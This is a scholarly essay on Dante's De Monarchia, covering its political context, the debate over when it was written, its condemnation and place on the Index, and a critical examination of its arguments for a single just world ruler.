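# Dante's De Monarchia and the argument for a single benevolent world ruler

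## The treatise and the quarrel between pope and emperor

*De Monarchia* is a Latin treatise on political authority by the Florentine poet Dante Alighieri (1265–1321). In its three books, Dante argues that the whole human race should live under one ruler in worldly matters, that this office belongs by right to the Roman emperor, and that the emperor's authority comes directly from God rather than through the pope. The title in the manuscripts is simply *Monarchia*, which many editors now use.

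Dante came to the subject after losing his place in Florentine politics. The Guelfs, who relied on the papacy for support, controlled Florence in his day, while their rivals, the Ghibellines, relied on the emperor. By 1300 the Florentine Guelfs had split into Blacks, who were close to papal and aristocratic interests, and Whites. Dante was a White, and that summer he served as one of the priors, the city's chief magistrates. In 1301 Pope Boniface VIII instigated a settlement that let the Blacks banish the White leaders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dante Alighieri* (2001). The new government condemned Dante in January 1302 while he was on an embassy to Rome, and he never returned home. The same entry attributes his turn towards the Empire partly to bitterness at Boniface and partly to a growing belief that only a strong central power could bring Italy peace. He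 did not simply become a Ghibelline, though. In *Dante on Monarchy*, the introduction to her English translation, Aurelia Henry (1904) points to the passage of the *Paradiso*, the last part of his *Divine Comedy*, in which he rebukes the Ghibellines for carrying the imperial eagle into quarrels that had nothing to do with the Empire.

In the second chapter of Book I, Dante defines temporal Monarchy, or the Empire, as "the government of one prince above all men in time" and over whatever time measures. "Temporal" means worldly as opposed to eternal. The prince is called the Monarch, and kings and cities continue to govern under him. Dante then asks three questions, one for each book. The first is whether the welfare of the world needs such a Monarchy, and the second is whether the Roman people took the office by right. The third is whether the Monarch's authority comes directly from God or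 from some minister or vicar of God, which readers of the time understood to mean the pope.

### The papal claim and the imperial one

Boniface had only recently issued the boldest statement of papal supremacy, the bull *Unam Sanctam* of 18 November 1302. It came at the end of what the historian Ciaramitaro describes as a long polemic between the papacy and the French crown. Boniface reasoned that the Church is one body and so has one head, Christ, whose vicar is the successor of Peter. He held that two swords, the spiritual and the material, are both in the Church's power. Priests wield the first, and kings and soldiers wield the second on the Church's behalf, at the priest's will and with his permission. The spiritual power judges an earthly power that errs, but only God can judge the highest spiritual power if it errs. Boniface closed by declaring that every human being must be subject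 to the pope to be saved.

Boniface's target was the king of France, but his reasoning applied even more easily to emperors, since an emperor needed a pope, or a pope's delegates, to crown him. Aurelia Henry repeats, as hearsay, a story that Boniface appeared before the pilgrims of 1300 with crown, sceptre and sword and announced that he was Caesar and emperor.

The emperors' side also claimed universal authority, based on Roman law, in which the emperor is lord of the world. *Come datare la Monarchia di Dante* (Chiesa and Tabarroni, 2020) describes a legal memorandum of 1312–13 that shows how far the lawyers would take this claim. Its author, probably the jurist Ugolino da Celle, argued that the pope could not halt a war the emperor had declared, because the emperor has no superior in worldly matters. He also argued that the king of Naples could not complain of invasion, because the emperor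 would only be taking back what had always been his.

Henry of Luxembourg, whom the German princes had elected king in 1308, crossed the Alps with an army in the autumn of 1310 to claim the imperial crown as Henry VII, at first with the blessing of Pope Clement V. Dante was overjoyed. In open letters he told the lords of Italy that they drank from the emperor's streams, sailed his seas, and held even their private property only under his law. He also told the Florentines that resistance was madness, and urged Henry to hurry. Florence and Robert of Anjou, the king of Naples, led the Guelf resistance, and Clement turned against the expedition. In June 1312 cardinals crowned Henry in the Lateran because Robert's troops barred the way to St Peter's. That autumn he besieged Florence but failed to take it. He died of fever near Siena in August 1313 while marching south against Robert. His death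 ended the only serious attempt in Dante's lifetime to restore the Empire's power in Italy.

### When Dante wrote it

Scholars still dispute whether Dante wrote the treatise before or after Emperor Henry VII's death, and the date makes some difference to how one reads it. In 1312 or 1313 Dante would have been arguing for a single ruler while Henry was a candidate for the role, whereas by about 1318 Henry had been dead for five years.

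Boccaccio, who wrote a life of Dante some thirty years after the poet's death, dated the book to Henry VII's arrival in Italy. Aurelia Henry quotes Boccaccio but warns that he is often unreliable. She also lists a third opinion, that Dante wrote the book in Florence before his exile. That view is now hard to defend. Dante argues in the treatise that Christ's trial before a Roman judge confirmed the Empire's jurisdiction over all humankind, and Chiesa and Tabarroni find no trace of this idea in the *Convivio*, the unfinished philosophical work from his first years in exile.

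Boccaccio is not the only evidence for a date of 1312–13. In his 1311 letter to Henry, Dante argued that the Son of God would not have chosen to be born under Augustus's census decree unless it came from a just ruler. Book II repeats the argument in nearly the same words and adds that God himself may have issued the decree through Caesar. Chiesa and Tabarroni take this addition as a sign that the treatise was written after the letter. It need not be much later. Lawyers were disputing the reach of the emperor's jurisdiction in 1312 and 1313, and Diego Quaglioni, a historian of law and an editor of the treatise, dates it to 1313 largely for that reason.

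The evidence against this is a single phrase in I.12. Where Dante calls freedom God's greatest gift to human nature, most manuscripts add *sicut in Paradiso Comedie iam dixi*, "as I have already said in the *Paradiso* of the *Comedy*". The reference fits, since Beatrice says the same of free will in the fifth canto. If the phrase was in Dante's original text, the treatise is later than that canto, which Placidi (2017), in *Dante and Cangrade*, dates to 1316 at the earliest. The older English translations omit the phrase because earlier editors had struck it out as an interpolation, which is why Aurelia Henry could write in 1904 that the treatise mentions none of Dante's other works.

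Pier Giorgio Ricci restored the phrase in his 1965 edition and called it absolutely authentic, and Prue Shaw kept it in her 2009 edition, now the standard text. It is complete in 18 of the 21 manuscripts, but Chiesa and Tabarroni are still sceptical. The first printed edition, of 1559, lacks the phrase, and in Shaw's family tree of the texts that edition alone represents one of three branches. However, it is a late and much reworked text, and its publisher may have cut the words himself. The three remaining manuscripts belong to one family. Two have a blank space where *Paradiso* should be, the only such gap in either manuscript, and the third has gibberish there. A fourth manuscript of the family does have the phrase, but it shows signs elsewhere of correction against an outside copy, so the common ancestor of the four was probably already defective here.

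The wording is also odd, because Dante does not refer the reader to another of his own books anywhere else in the treatise. He cites Aristotle and Scripture, and a poem adds nothing to a proof. Signori reaches a similar verdict in *Alcune note a margine di Monarchia I XII*, because the chapter cites mostly philosophical authorities and the phrase does not fit its context. Chiesa and Tabarroni suggest, though they admit they cannot prove it, that an early reader wrote "as he has said in the *Paradiso*" in a margin, and that a copyist moved the note into the text and changed the verb to the first person.

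Anyone who dates the treatise to Henry's lifetime has to remove the phrase from the text or treat it as Dante's own later insertion, while the late dating does not depend on it. Placidi also points to a plausible occasion for the treatise. Cangrande della Scala, lord of Verona and Dante's patron, held the title of imperial vicar from Henry VII. From 1316 Pope John XXII pressed him to give it up. Papal envoys reached Verona in the summer of 1317, and excommunication followed in April 1318. Cangrande's court would have had a use for a proof that emperors do not owe their power to the pope. But no document connects the treatise with the negotiations, and there is no evidence that anyone read it while Dante was alive.

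Chiesa and Tabarroni suggest, as a compromise, that Dante conceived the work in Henry's time and kept refining it for years. This seems to fit the evidence most easily, if only because it needs the least support from it. Whatever the date, Dante never names Henry in the treatise and writes of the Monarch throughout as an office. He meant the argument to apply no matter who held that office, or even if it was vacant.

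### Rome's right and the emperor's independence

Dante argues in Book I that the world needs a Monarch, and in Book II he explains why the Monarch should be Roman. He admits that he once thought Rome had won its supremacy by violence alone. He changed his mind because he came to believe that right, in human affairs, is whatever God wills, and that outward signs reveal God's will. He argues that the noblest people deserve the first place, and that the Romans are the noblest because they descend from Aeneas, whose ancestors and wives came from all three known continents. God also helped Rome with miracles: a shield fell from heaven, a goose gave warning of the Gauls on the Capitol, and a hailstorm held back Hannibal. Dante adds that whoever aims at the public good aims at right, and he cites Cicero to show that the Romans conquered for the good of the conquered. Rome also won the empire of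 the world after the Assyrians, Egyptians, Persians and Macedonians had competed for it, and Dante holds that a people has a right to what it wins in a fair trial by combat, because God is the judge. He allows such combat only for love of justice, and only when every other way of settling the dispute has failed. He then turns to arguments for Christians, and the boldest is about the crucifixion. Christ's death could punish the sin of the whole human race only if the judge had jurisdiction over the whole human race. Pilate judged as deputy of the emperor Tiberius, so Tiberius's jurisdiction must have been universal and lawful. Few readers now find any of this persuasive, and Vicinanza (2024), in *Monarchia, an Introduction or Dante and the Goal of Humankind*, finds very few of the treatise's arguments of significant interest today. The argument from victory is particularly weak because, without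 Dante's faith in providence, it would justify any conqueror who had won.

In Book III, Dante disputes the claim that the emperor's authority comes from the pope. He refuses to debate opponents who act from greed, or canon lawyers who know only papal decrees, and addresses those who defend papal supremacy out of honest zeal. Their favourite argument was that God made two great lights, the sun and the moon, and that worldly power takes its authority from the pope as the moon takes its light from the sun. Dante replies that God made the lights on the fourth day and man on the sixth. Both governments are remedies for the weakness of sin, and it would have been absurd to supply the remedy before there was anyone to sin. Even if the comparison stands, he adds, the moon does not owe its existence or its motion to the sun. It receives extra light and works better for it, as the emperor does with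 the pope's blessing. Papal defenders also cited Luke's Gospel, where the disciples tell Christ "here are two swords", and took the swords to stand for spiritual and worldly power. Dante, who gives the line to Peter, reads it literally. Christ had warned the disciples to arm for what was coming, and Peter, who habitually spoke before he thought, told him what weapons they had. The Donation of Constantine purported to be the deed by which the first Christian emperor gave Rome and the western Empire to the pope. Lorenzo Valla exposed it as a forgery in 1440, but Dante took it for genuine and argued that it was void. An emperor holds the Empire in order to keep it whole, so he has no power to give pieces away. Christ forbade his disciples to own gold and silver, so the Church had no power to receive them and could hold property only as a steward for the poor.

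The last chapter makes the positive argument. Human beings are the only creatures with two final ends, because they are part corruptible and part incorruptible. One end is happiness in this life, which they reach through philosophy and the moral and intellectual virtues; the other is eternal life, which they reach through revelation and faith, hope and charity. Greed would turn people away from both ends if nobody restrained them, so God has provided the emperor to guide them to the first and the pope to guide them to the second. Great Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of Dante* contrasts this with Thomas Aquinas, who thought Aristotle's rational virtues good but ranked them below the Christian ones, whereas Dante gives reason and religion independent spheres. In his closing lines, however, Dante grants that earthly happiness is in some way ordered towards eternal happiness, and that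 Caesar owes Peter the reverence of a first-born son. A papal theologian could fairly ask why the guide to the higher end should not then direct the guide to the lower.

### The burning and the Index

The treatise became notorious after Dante's death. Louis of Bavaria, elected king in Germany in 1314 against a rival, never obtained Pope John XXII's recognition. In 1328 he took the imperial crown in Rome without John and set up a pope of his own. According to Boccaccio, whom Aurelia Henry translates, Louis's supporters found the arguments they needed in Dante's little-known book, which then became famous. The Dominican Guido Vernani wrote a refutation. In 1329, after Louis had gone home, the papal legate in northern Italy, Cardinal Bertrand du Pouget, had the book burned as heretical at Bologna. Boccaccio adds that the cardinal wanted to burn Dante's bones as well, but two noblemen, a Florentine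 and a lord of Ravenna, talked him out of it.

The formal ban came much later, in 1559, though some reference works wrongly date it to 1585. According to Sberlati, in *Fortuna (e sfortuna) della Monarchia in età di antico regime*, the treatise appeared in a Venetian list of forbidden books in 1549 and in the first official Roman Index, under Paul IV, in 1559, and the Index that followed the Council of Trent confirmed the ban. Ardizzone (2018), in *Dante as Political Theorist*, also gives 1559. In October of that year Johann Oporinus printed the Latin text for the first time, in Protestant Basel, and a German translation followed there before the end of the year. Protestant writers later cited Dante as an early witness against Rome, which Sberlati considers a deliberate distortion, since Dante never questioned the pope's authority over souls. The treatise stayed on the Index until 1881. Forty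 years later, Benedict XV devoted an encyclical to Dante as one of the great geniuses of the Catholic faith. Ardizzone observes that he drew on the *Monarchia* among other works but did not mention how the Church had treated it.

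## Why the world should have one ruler

Book I contains eleven proofs that the world needs a Monarch, one per chapter, followed by an appeal to history. Before presenting them, Dante tries to establish humankind's purpose. He argues that in practical matters everything depends on the purpose, just as a carpenter cuts wood differently for a house than for a ship. He calls it "folly", in the English translation at Project Gutenberg, to think that each particular society has a purpose but humankind as a whole has none.

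### What humankind is for

The argument of I.3 and I.4 runs as follows:

1. God and nature make nothing in vain. Whatever they create exists for the sake of some activity.
2. Humankind as a whole therefore has an activity of its own, which no single person, household, neighbourhood, city or kingdom can complete.
3. That activity must use the capacity that only human beings have, which is the possible intellect.
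4. No person or particular community can realise the whole of this capacity at one time, so it takes a multitude.
5. An individual grows wise in rest and quiet, and what is true of the part is true of the whole. Humankind therefore does its work best in peace.
6. Universal peace is therefore the best of all the means to human happiness.

Dante argues by elimination that only human beings have a "possible intellect", the scholastic term for a capacity to understand that has to be developed. Elements exist, minerals are compounds, plants live and animals perceive, so none of these features is unique to humans. Angels understand, but without interruption, so they have nothing left to develop. In Aurelia Henry's translation, humankind's task is to keep the "entire capacity of the possible intellect" constantly in use, first in thought and then in action. Vicinanza, following Ruedi Imbach, takes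 this to mean knowing everything that can be known, and thinks the treatise is still worth reading because of this collective goal.

The step from 1 to 2 is doubtful. Every created thing may have its own activity, but it does not follow that humankind is a created thing distinct from the people in it. Dante relies on the comparison that just as nature makes the thumb, the hand and the whole man for different purposes, so the person, the household, the city, the kingdom and the human race each have a different purpose. *A propósito de Guido Vernani, el averroísmo y la modernidad* (Pérez Carrasco, 2023) explains how Guido Vernani, the Dominican who wrote the refutation, attacked this comparison. A hand is a part of a man and differs in kind from an eye. Peter and Paul are not parts of humanity in this sense, because each is a complete human being and so has the same final end as the other and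 as the whole race.

Bruno Nardi, a twentieth-century historian of medieval philosophy, replied that Dante called the ends "other" but never said they differ in kind. On Nardi's reading, each person does to a limited extent what humankind does more fully. That makes the premise coherent but less useful to Dante. If humankind's task is only more of what each person already does, separate kingdoms at peace with one another could carry it out together.

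### The charge of Averroism

Vernani thought the fourth step was the worst error. In it, Dante says that Averroes, the twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher, agrees with him in his commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul*. Averroes taught there that all human beings share a single possible intellect, which Christian theologians could not accept because it ruled out personal immortality. Vernani concluded that Dante's argument implied the same doctrine, and he refuted it mostly with arguments he took from Thomas Aquinas. He argued that a soul without its own power of thinking would not think at all, and that no one could be called wise or prudent, since wisdom and prudence are virtues of the intellect.

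According to Roberto Lambertini, in Veglia, Paolini and Parmeggiani's *Il mondo errante* (2013), Nardi held that the charge of Averroism was unfounded. Individuals face obstacles and die, so a species needs many of them, both at once and in succession, to reach a perfection that none can reach alone. Nardi admitted that this idea was familiar among followers of Averroes, but it does not require a shared mind. He seems to be right about the logic, since a thousand people can together read a library too large for any one of them without sharing a mind. Dante also rejects the doctrine of the single intellect in the *Purgatorio*.

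Still, Vernani had some excuse. Dante compares the possible intellect with prime matter, the formless stuff that underlies all physical things and needs a multitude of them to realise its capacity. Anyone who takes the comparison strictly will picture the intellect, too, as one thing that many people share. Pérez Carrasco adds that Dante moves between the capacity of "man" and the capacity of "humankind" without marking the change, and cites Étienne Gilson, who thought Dante had invited the accusation by naming Averroes. Nardi himself wrote in 1921 that the treatise came close to a "political Averroism", but he was referring to the independence that Dante gave to philosophy and the Empire, not to the number of intellects.

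Dante's case for a Monarch does not depend on who was right, because it needs only a common task that peace makes easier. He still has to show that peace requires a single ruler.

### Households, armies and the heavens

In I.5 Dante takes from Aristotle's *Politics* the principle that where several things work towards one end, one of them must rule and the others obey. He applies it first to the individual, whose reason governs his other powers. A father governs the household, and Dante quotes a proverbial curse that wishes a man an equal in his own home. A village has its headman, a city has its ruler even under a bad constitution, and a kingdom without a king falls to ruin. Dante concludes that humankind must have one ruler because it also has one end.

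The next four chapters vary this argument. Soldiers are ordered among themselves for the sake of their order under the general, and since every kingdom has this higher order under one ruler, humankind should have it too (I.6). Kingdoms are parts of humankind as humankind is part of the universe, and since the universe has one prince, God, humankind should also have one (I.7). Humankind is at its best when it is most like God, and since God is one, it is most like him when united under one prince (I.8). A son does well to follow a perfect father, and Dante takes humankind to be a child of the heavens because Aristotle says that man and the sun together generate man. Since one mover governs all the heavens with one motion, humankind should also have one ruler (I.9).

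What is true of each part need not be true of the whole. Every kingdom could have a king without there being one king of all kingdoms, just as every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. In I.5, Dante does not quite make the mistake of inferring a single world ruler from the fact that each smaller group has a ruler, because he starts from a general principle and offers the household and the city as evidence for it. But this evidence applies to humankind only if humankind resembles a household or a city in whatever makes a single head useful there.

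William of Ockham, an English Franciscan who supported Louis of Bavaria against the papacy, raised this difficulty a generation after Dante. His *Dialogus* sets out arguments for and against a world emperor without saying which side he favours. In John Kilcullen's summary, one speaker argues that a single ruler is good for every kingdom and so must be good for the world. The reply is that what is good for the part is good for the whole only when the same reasons apply to both. A kingdom may have a suitable candidate when the world has none, or a world ruler may provoke revolts that a king would not. Another argument in the *Dialogus* uses the same reasoning from part to whole against a world ruler. It starts from God's displeasure when the Israelites asked for a king, and concludes that if one ruler was bad for a part of humankind, one ruler must be bad for all of it.

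The example of the city is also weak because several people can govern a city together, as Dante himself had done as one of the priors of Florence. Ockham allows that in an aristocracy or a democracy several people can hold the highest office jointly, provided they decide together and so act in place of one. Dante's examples therefore support at most a single government, which a council could provide. The proof from likeness to God has the same gap. Dante says it is "evident" that humankind can be united only under one prince, but this is what he set out to prove. His argument from the heavens relies on medieval astronomy, which few people would now accept as a basis for government.

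### The judge above all other judges

The proof in I.10 is much better, and it doesn't rely on the possible intellect or the heavens. Dante says that wherever a dispute can arise, there must be a way to judge it. Any two princes who are not subject to each other can fall into dispute, through their own fault or their subjects'. Neither can judge the other, because equals have no authority over equals, so they need a third prince whose wider jurisdiction covers both. If this third prince is the Monarch, the proof is complete. If not, he has an equal with whom he may also fall into dispute, and those two need another judge. The series cannot go on for ever, so it must end in a first and highest judge who settles all disputes, directly or through others.

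The conclusion does follow if there are finitely many princes and every judge must outrank both parties. Say that one prince outranks another if he has authority over him, directly or through princes in between, and that nobody outranks himself. Start with any prince, move to one who outranks him, and keep going. No prince can appear twice in this sequence, because he would then outrank himself. Since there are finitely many princes, the sequence must end with someone whom nobody outranks. Call him M. If there were another such prince, N, neither could judge the other, so their disputes would need a judge who outranked both, but nobody outranks either of them. M is therefore the only such prince. Every sequence ends with him, so he outranks all the others and is Dante's Monarch.

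The questionable premise is that a judge must outrank the parties. Suppose there are only three kingdoms, Castile, Aragon and Portugal, and their kings agree that whenever two of them quarrel, the third will decide. Every dispute between two kings then has a judge, no king judges his own case, and there is no Monarch. Castile has authority over Aragon when Aragon quarrels with Portugal, and Aragon has the same authority over Castile when Castile does. Because this authority comes from an agreement and lasts only for the case in hand, it doesn't rank the kings, and following the proof from each judge to a higher one would lead in a circle. Part of this happened in 1304, during Dante's lifetime, when King Denis of Portugal was among the arbitrators who divided Murcia between Castile and Aragon.

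A medieval lawyer might have objected that no one is the judge of his own judge, a maxim that appears in the *Dialogus* as a reason why the emperor cannot judge the pope. But not everyone accepted it. John of Paris, a Dominican who supported the French crown, wrote a treatise on royal and papal power in 1302 and 1303. In *John of Paris on why kings not popes or emperors should rule*, Andrew Latham (2019) writes that John thought neither power stood above the other in general, but that the Church could punish a king who would not give up his sins and the temporal power could depose a pope who persisted in error.

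If the three kings judged one another's disputes, an arbitrator might favour a neighbour who would soon be judging him, and if all three quarrelled over the same province, nobody impartial would be left. A king who lost might also ignore the ruling, and then the other two would have to enforce it. Dante could fairly say that a Monarch would do the job better, but he makes the stronger claim that there has to be one. Kilcullen summarises a reply in the *Dialogus* that makes the weaker claim, that a single supreme judge usually, but not always, settles disputes more fairly. There are also arrangements between the three kings and a single Monarch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts that in 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent congress to decide the quarrels of Europe's princes, who would all take up arms against any member that defied it.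 Such a congress would have the wider jurisdiction that Dante asks for, but no one prince would hold it.

A Monarch's own disputes with a king would also lack an impartial judge. Dante can answer that the Monarch judges them because the king is subject to him, but then the Monarch judges his own case. If that is acceptable, the proof was never meant to secure impartiality, and if it is not, the Monarch needs a judge above him, who needs another in turn, without end. The question had practical importance, since the legal memorandum of 1312–13 had denied the king of Naples any ground for complaint against Henry VII. Dante tries to avoid the problem by arguing that the Monarch has nothing left to desire and so no motive to judge unfairly, which makes the argument depend heavily on the Monarch's character. Vernani agreed that lesser powers need a judge above them, but he gave the role to the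 pope.

### One ruler, many laws

In Book I, chapter 14, Dante argues that if one agent can do what two do together, the second is superfluous, and that God and nature dislike anything superfluous. Since one supreme prince can govern humankind, he concludes that it is better for one to do so.

Dante's Monarch lays down a common rule in matters that concern everyone, for the sake of peace, and kings apply it to their own peoples. Dante compares this to practical reasoning, in which a person takes a general premise, adds a particular one and draws a conclusion about what to do. The Monarch does not decide every petty case in every town, because peoples live under different conditions and need different laws. Dante's examples are the Scythians, who live in the far north with almost unbearable cold and very unequal days and nights, and the Garamantes, who live at the equator, where day and night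 are equal and it is too hot for many clothes. He also cites Moses, who kept the more serious judgements for himself and left the lesser ones to the elders of the tribes.

Limiting the Monarch to common matters makes the scheme more sensible but weakens the argument from economy. Kings are evidently still needed, so the principle applies only to those matters, and even there it assumes that one man can do the work. Dante also does not say who decides which matters are common. Presumably the Monarch would, and he could then expand his own authority.

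John of Paris denied that one man could rule the world. The extracts from his treatise at Fordham University give three reasons why the Church should have one head and the world should not. First, climates and physical constitutions differ, so secular government has to differ. Second, a priest exercises authority through words, which carry a long way, but a ruler has to wield the sword by hand and cannot easily reach distant subjects. Third, laymen, unlike the Church, own their property individually, so they need no common administrator for it.

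Dante's qualification answers the objection about climates, since his Garamantes keep their own laws. The objection about property is also less damaging than it looks, because owners who manage their own land still quarrel over boundaries, as kings do, and Dante wants a Monarch mainly to settle quarrels. The objection about the sword is serious. Kings can enforce the Monarch's rule on their subjects, but someone must enforce it on the kings, and Henry VII had been unable to take even Florence. However, John's objection depends on the transport and weapons of 1302, so it could not show that a world ruler would always be impractical.

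This reflects a deeper disagreement about which community is complete. John held that a household or village is too small to supply everything needed for a good life, and an empire is too large to govern. A kingdom can provide food, clothing and protection for a whole lifetime, so, as Latham explains, John considered it the complete community and found nothing in natural law that obliges everyone to obey one ruler. Dante has to answer that people need something no kingdom can give them. That could be the full use of the possible intellect, but if kingdoms can share that work, as Nardi's reading allows, the remaining candidate is peace between kingdoms. John offers less on this point, because he accepts that the Church needs a supreme authority to keep disagreements over doctrine from dividing it, but leaves kings with no judge above them when they disagree over territory.

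### Concord and the peace of Augustus

The last of the eleven proofs (I.15) starts from the metaphysical claim that whatever has most being has most unity, and whatever has most unity is best. Dante concludes that unity is the root of good and plurality the root of evil. Concord, which he defines as the uniform movement of many wills, is a kind of unity, and humankind at its best is a concord. But the pleasures of youth lead people's wills astray, so they need direction, and they can all move together only if one will, which must be the Monarch's, directs the rest.

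Dante's illustration of concord weakens his argument for a single ruler. He says that clods of earth are in concord because they all fall towards the centre, and flames because they all rise. Each clod falls by its own weight, not because another directs it, and they agree because of what they have in common. People might likewise agree because they want the same thing, without anyone to command them. Dante's remark about youth is meant to show why people still need a ruler, but it shows only that each person needs some guide. Parents, teachers and city magistrates could fill that role without all answering to the same man.

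Finally, in I.16, Dante argues from experience. He says that since the fall of Adam and Eve, the whole world has been at peace only once, under Augustus, when there was a perfect Monarchy. In his view, the Son of God either waited for this peace before being born or brought it about himself. Dante cites historians, poets, the Gospel of Luke and St Paul, who called that age "the fulness of the times". He says ambition has torn the world apart ever since, and he describes humankind as a beast with many heads.

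Augustus's reign is a single case, and it was less peaceful than Dante claims. Augustus did end a long series of civil wars, which counts in favour of one ruler. But he had fought in several of them to gain power, and his armies went on fighting in Spain, the Balkans and Germany, where three legions were destroyed in AD 9. Parthia and everything east of it lay outside his rule. Later emperors held the same office, yet Dante does not credit any of them with universal peace. He could say that their Monarchy was imperfect, but if only a peaceful Monarchy counts as perfect, no war could be evidence against it. The *Dialogus* has a plainer explanation. In Kilcullen's summary, a man may be lord of the world by right while so many people rebel against him that he has less power to keep the peace than several independent rulers would have.

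## Why the ruler would be just

A supreme judge over all princes would be an improvement only if he judged fairly. Dante argues in I.11 that he would. Justice itself, like whiteness, has no degrees, he says, but people have more or less of it depending on how much of its opposite they also have. A person may have desires that conflict with justice, or may want to be just but lack the power to give others their due. Justice is therefore strongest in the world when it belongs to whoever is most willing and most able to act on it. Dante concludes that justice is strongest only under a Monarch, because only the Monarch is both.

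Dante also states the argument in letters: all B is A, nothing but C is A, and therefore nothing but C is B. This is valid, but it shows only that justice could not be strongest in anyone except the Monarch, not that the Monarch is just. Similarly, if only someone with a boat can reach an island, and only Peter has a boat, then only Peter can reach it, but he may never go. Dante may have noticed this gap, because he writes a little later that where a Monarch reigns justice is strongest, "or at least may be".

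### Nothing left to want

Dante argues that the Monarch would be just because he would be free of cupidity, Dante's word for grasping desire, which some translators render as "appetite" or "greed". Following Aristotle, he holds that cupidity is the chief enemy of justice and the only thing in the will that opposes it. He reasons that a passion cannot exist without an object, and that the Monarch has nothing to desire because his jurisdiction ends only at the ocean. The king of Castile, by contrast, has Aragon on his border and can always want more. Dante also cites Aristotle's advice that judges should decide nothing that the law can settle, because cupidity easily perverts their minds. This advice fits his conclusion badly, since it protects people from a judge's desires by leaving him less to decide, and Dante would put one judge over the whole world.

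Dante had already used a version of this argument in the *Convivio*. In chapter 4 of *The Convivio, Book 4*, an English translation on Digital Dante, he observes that people are never content with limited land and always seek glory through conquest. Kingdoms therefore fight, and their wars bring misery to cities, neighbourhoods and households. His remedy is a prince who, "possessing all things and being unable to desire anything else", keeps the kings content within their borders. This version is more about peace than justice. Its prince also possesses everything, whereas in the *Monarchia* Dante refers only to the ruler's jurisdiction.

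The argument doesn't quite work whether the Monarch has only jurisdiction over the world or owns everything in it. If he has only jurisdiction, he may still want the land, money and horses that his subjects own. If he owns everything, he cannot steal, but only because nobody else owns anything, and a farmer whose land he takes has no ground for complaint.

A ruler can also want things unrelated to territory, such as revenge or fame. Dante mentions King David twice in I.13, once as the "most holy king" who prayed for justice and once as a sinner whom God rebuked. A kingdom that reached the ocean would not have prevented David's best-known sin in the Bible, which was to take the wife of Uriah, one of his own soldiers, and arrange Uriah's death.

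Dante gives some of the best reasons to doubt that having everything cures desire. Later in Book IV of the *Convivio*, he writes that riches promise satisfaction but bring a worse thirst, and then the fear of losing them. Merchants who carry money tremble when the wind moves the leaves. He adds that every kind of acquisition increases desire. A person wants an apple as a child, then a little bird, and later fine clothes, a horse, a woman, modest wealth and greater wealth, because the soul is looking for God and mistakes each of these for him. By this account, a man who became lord of the world would still be looking. Dante could reply that such a man, with nothing left to seek on earth, would turn to God, though he also says that a traveller on the wrong road never comes to rest.

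Fear of loss is a particular problem, since the Monarch has more to lose than anyone. Dante answers that a man who is really a Monarch cannot have enemies. By definition he has no foreign enemies, but he may have rebels. Henry VII regarded his most determined opponents, Florence and the king of Naples, as his subjects.

A ruler may also want things for his children. Rudolf of Habsburg, elected king in Germany in 1273, gave Austria to his sons and tried to get the princes to choose one of them, Albert, as his successor. In the *Purgatorio*, Dante accuses Rudolf and Albert of letting Italy go to ruin because cupidity kept them in Germany. He could say that neither was a true Monarch. The *Convivio* calls Frederick II, who died in 1250, the last Roman emperor up to that time, even though Rudolf and Albert had been elected since. But a true Monarch could also have sons and want things for them.

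Dante's argument also leaves out how the ruler came to rule the world. If conquest comes from minds that are never content, whoever conquered the world would probably be the least content of all. In I.13, Dante says that people acquire a disposition more easily the less they have of its contrary, and quotes the physician Galen's remark that people with false opinions need twice as long to learn. By that reasoning, a conqueror would find justice harder to learn after a lifetime of wanting more. Dante replies in the *Convivio* that God chose the Romans to rule and used force only as a smith uses a hammer, but this will persuade only those who share his view of providence. A better answer is that emperors in Dante's day were elected. But Henry VII's election did not give him control even of Italy, and he had to fight for it.

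Dante sometimes makes a weaker claim, that the Monarch has nothing to tempt him "or, at least, less than any other man". This is plausible for one kind of desire, the desire for land. Kings and cities in Dante's time often attacked their neighbours to take land, but the Monarch would have no neighbours. However, Dante says in I.11 that justice reaches further the more power the just man has. The same is true of injustice, so a Monarch with half a king's cupidity and many times his power could do more harm than the king.

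### Love, freedom and service

A ruler without cupidity could still be indifferent to his subjects, so Dante adds that the Monarch will love them. Charity, or rightly directed love, sharpens justice, while cupidity clouds it. Dante argues that people love most what is nearest to them. The Monarch is near to all of humanity, while other princes are near to only part of it, and only through him. Dante also argues that the more universal a cause is, the more truly it is a cause, and the more it loves its effects. The Monarch is the most universal cause of people's living well, so he must love their good the most.

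The argument from nearness confuses closeness in a chain of authority with acquaintance. A king may know that a town's bridge has collapsed when the Monarch has never heard of the town. The argument from causes is circular, because the Monarch causes people to live well only if he governs well, and his love was supposed to explain why he would. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, thought that love weakens as it spreads. In lectures quoted in Fang's *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), he says that the friend of all humanity dissipates his affection and loses his attachment to individual people, though Kant still greatly values a general love of humanity. Dante is also cautious, saying that the Monarch is the one by whom people "are, or ought to be, most loved".

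In I.12 Dante argues that humankind is at its best when it is most free, and that it is most free under a Monarch. He begins with freedom of the will. A person perceives something, judges it good or bad, and then pursues or avoids it. The judgement is free only if it guides desire rather than being determined by it, as it always is in animals. Dante then cites Aristotle's definition of a free person as one who exists for his own sake and not for another's. He says that people live like this only under a Monarch, who corrects the democracies, oligarchies and tyrannies that would otherwise enslave them.

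These are different kinds of freedom, since a slave may have perfect control of his desires and a citizen of a well-governed city may have none. Dante does little to connect the two. Even the political claim requires a world ruler only if nobody else can correct a bad government.

The chapter is more convincing about what rulers are for. Dante argues that consuls exist for the sake of citizens and kings for the sake of their nations. A ruler is master over the means of government but a servant to others in its end, so the Monarch is "the servant of all". This purpose binds him when he makes laws. His subjects can judge him by it, but it does not ensure that he will rule justly.

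### The man and the office

Guido Vernani accepted much of this. He wrote his refutation in Bologna sometime between 1327 and 1334, according to Pérez Carrasco. Roberto Lambertini's chapter in Veglia and colleagues quotes Vernani's view that under a single ruler the human race would live in true peace, one law would easily settle any disputes, and justice would be pure. But he denied that an emperor could be that ruler. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that a king should surpass all his subjects together in virtue, so a king of the whole world would have to surpass all humankind. Vernani held that no mere human being had ever done so, and that only Christ, who was God as well as man, was a true Monarch. Christ left Peter and Peter's successors in his place when he ascended to heaven, Vernani argued, so everyone must obey the pope.

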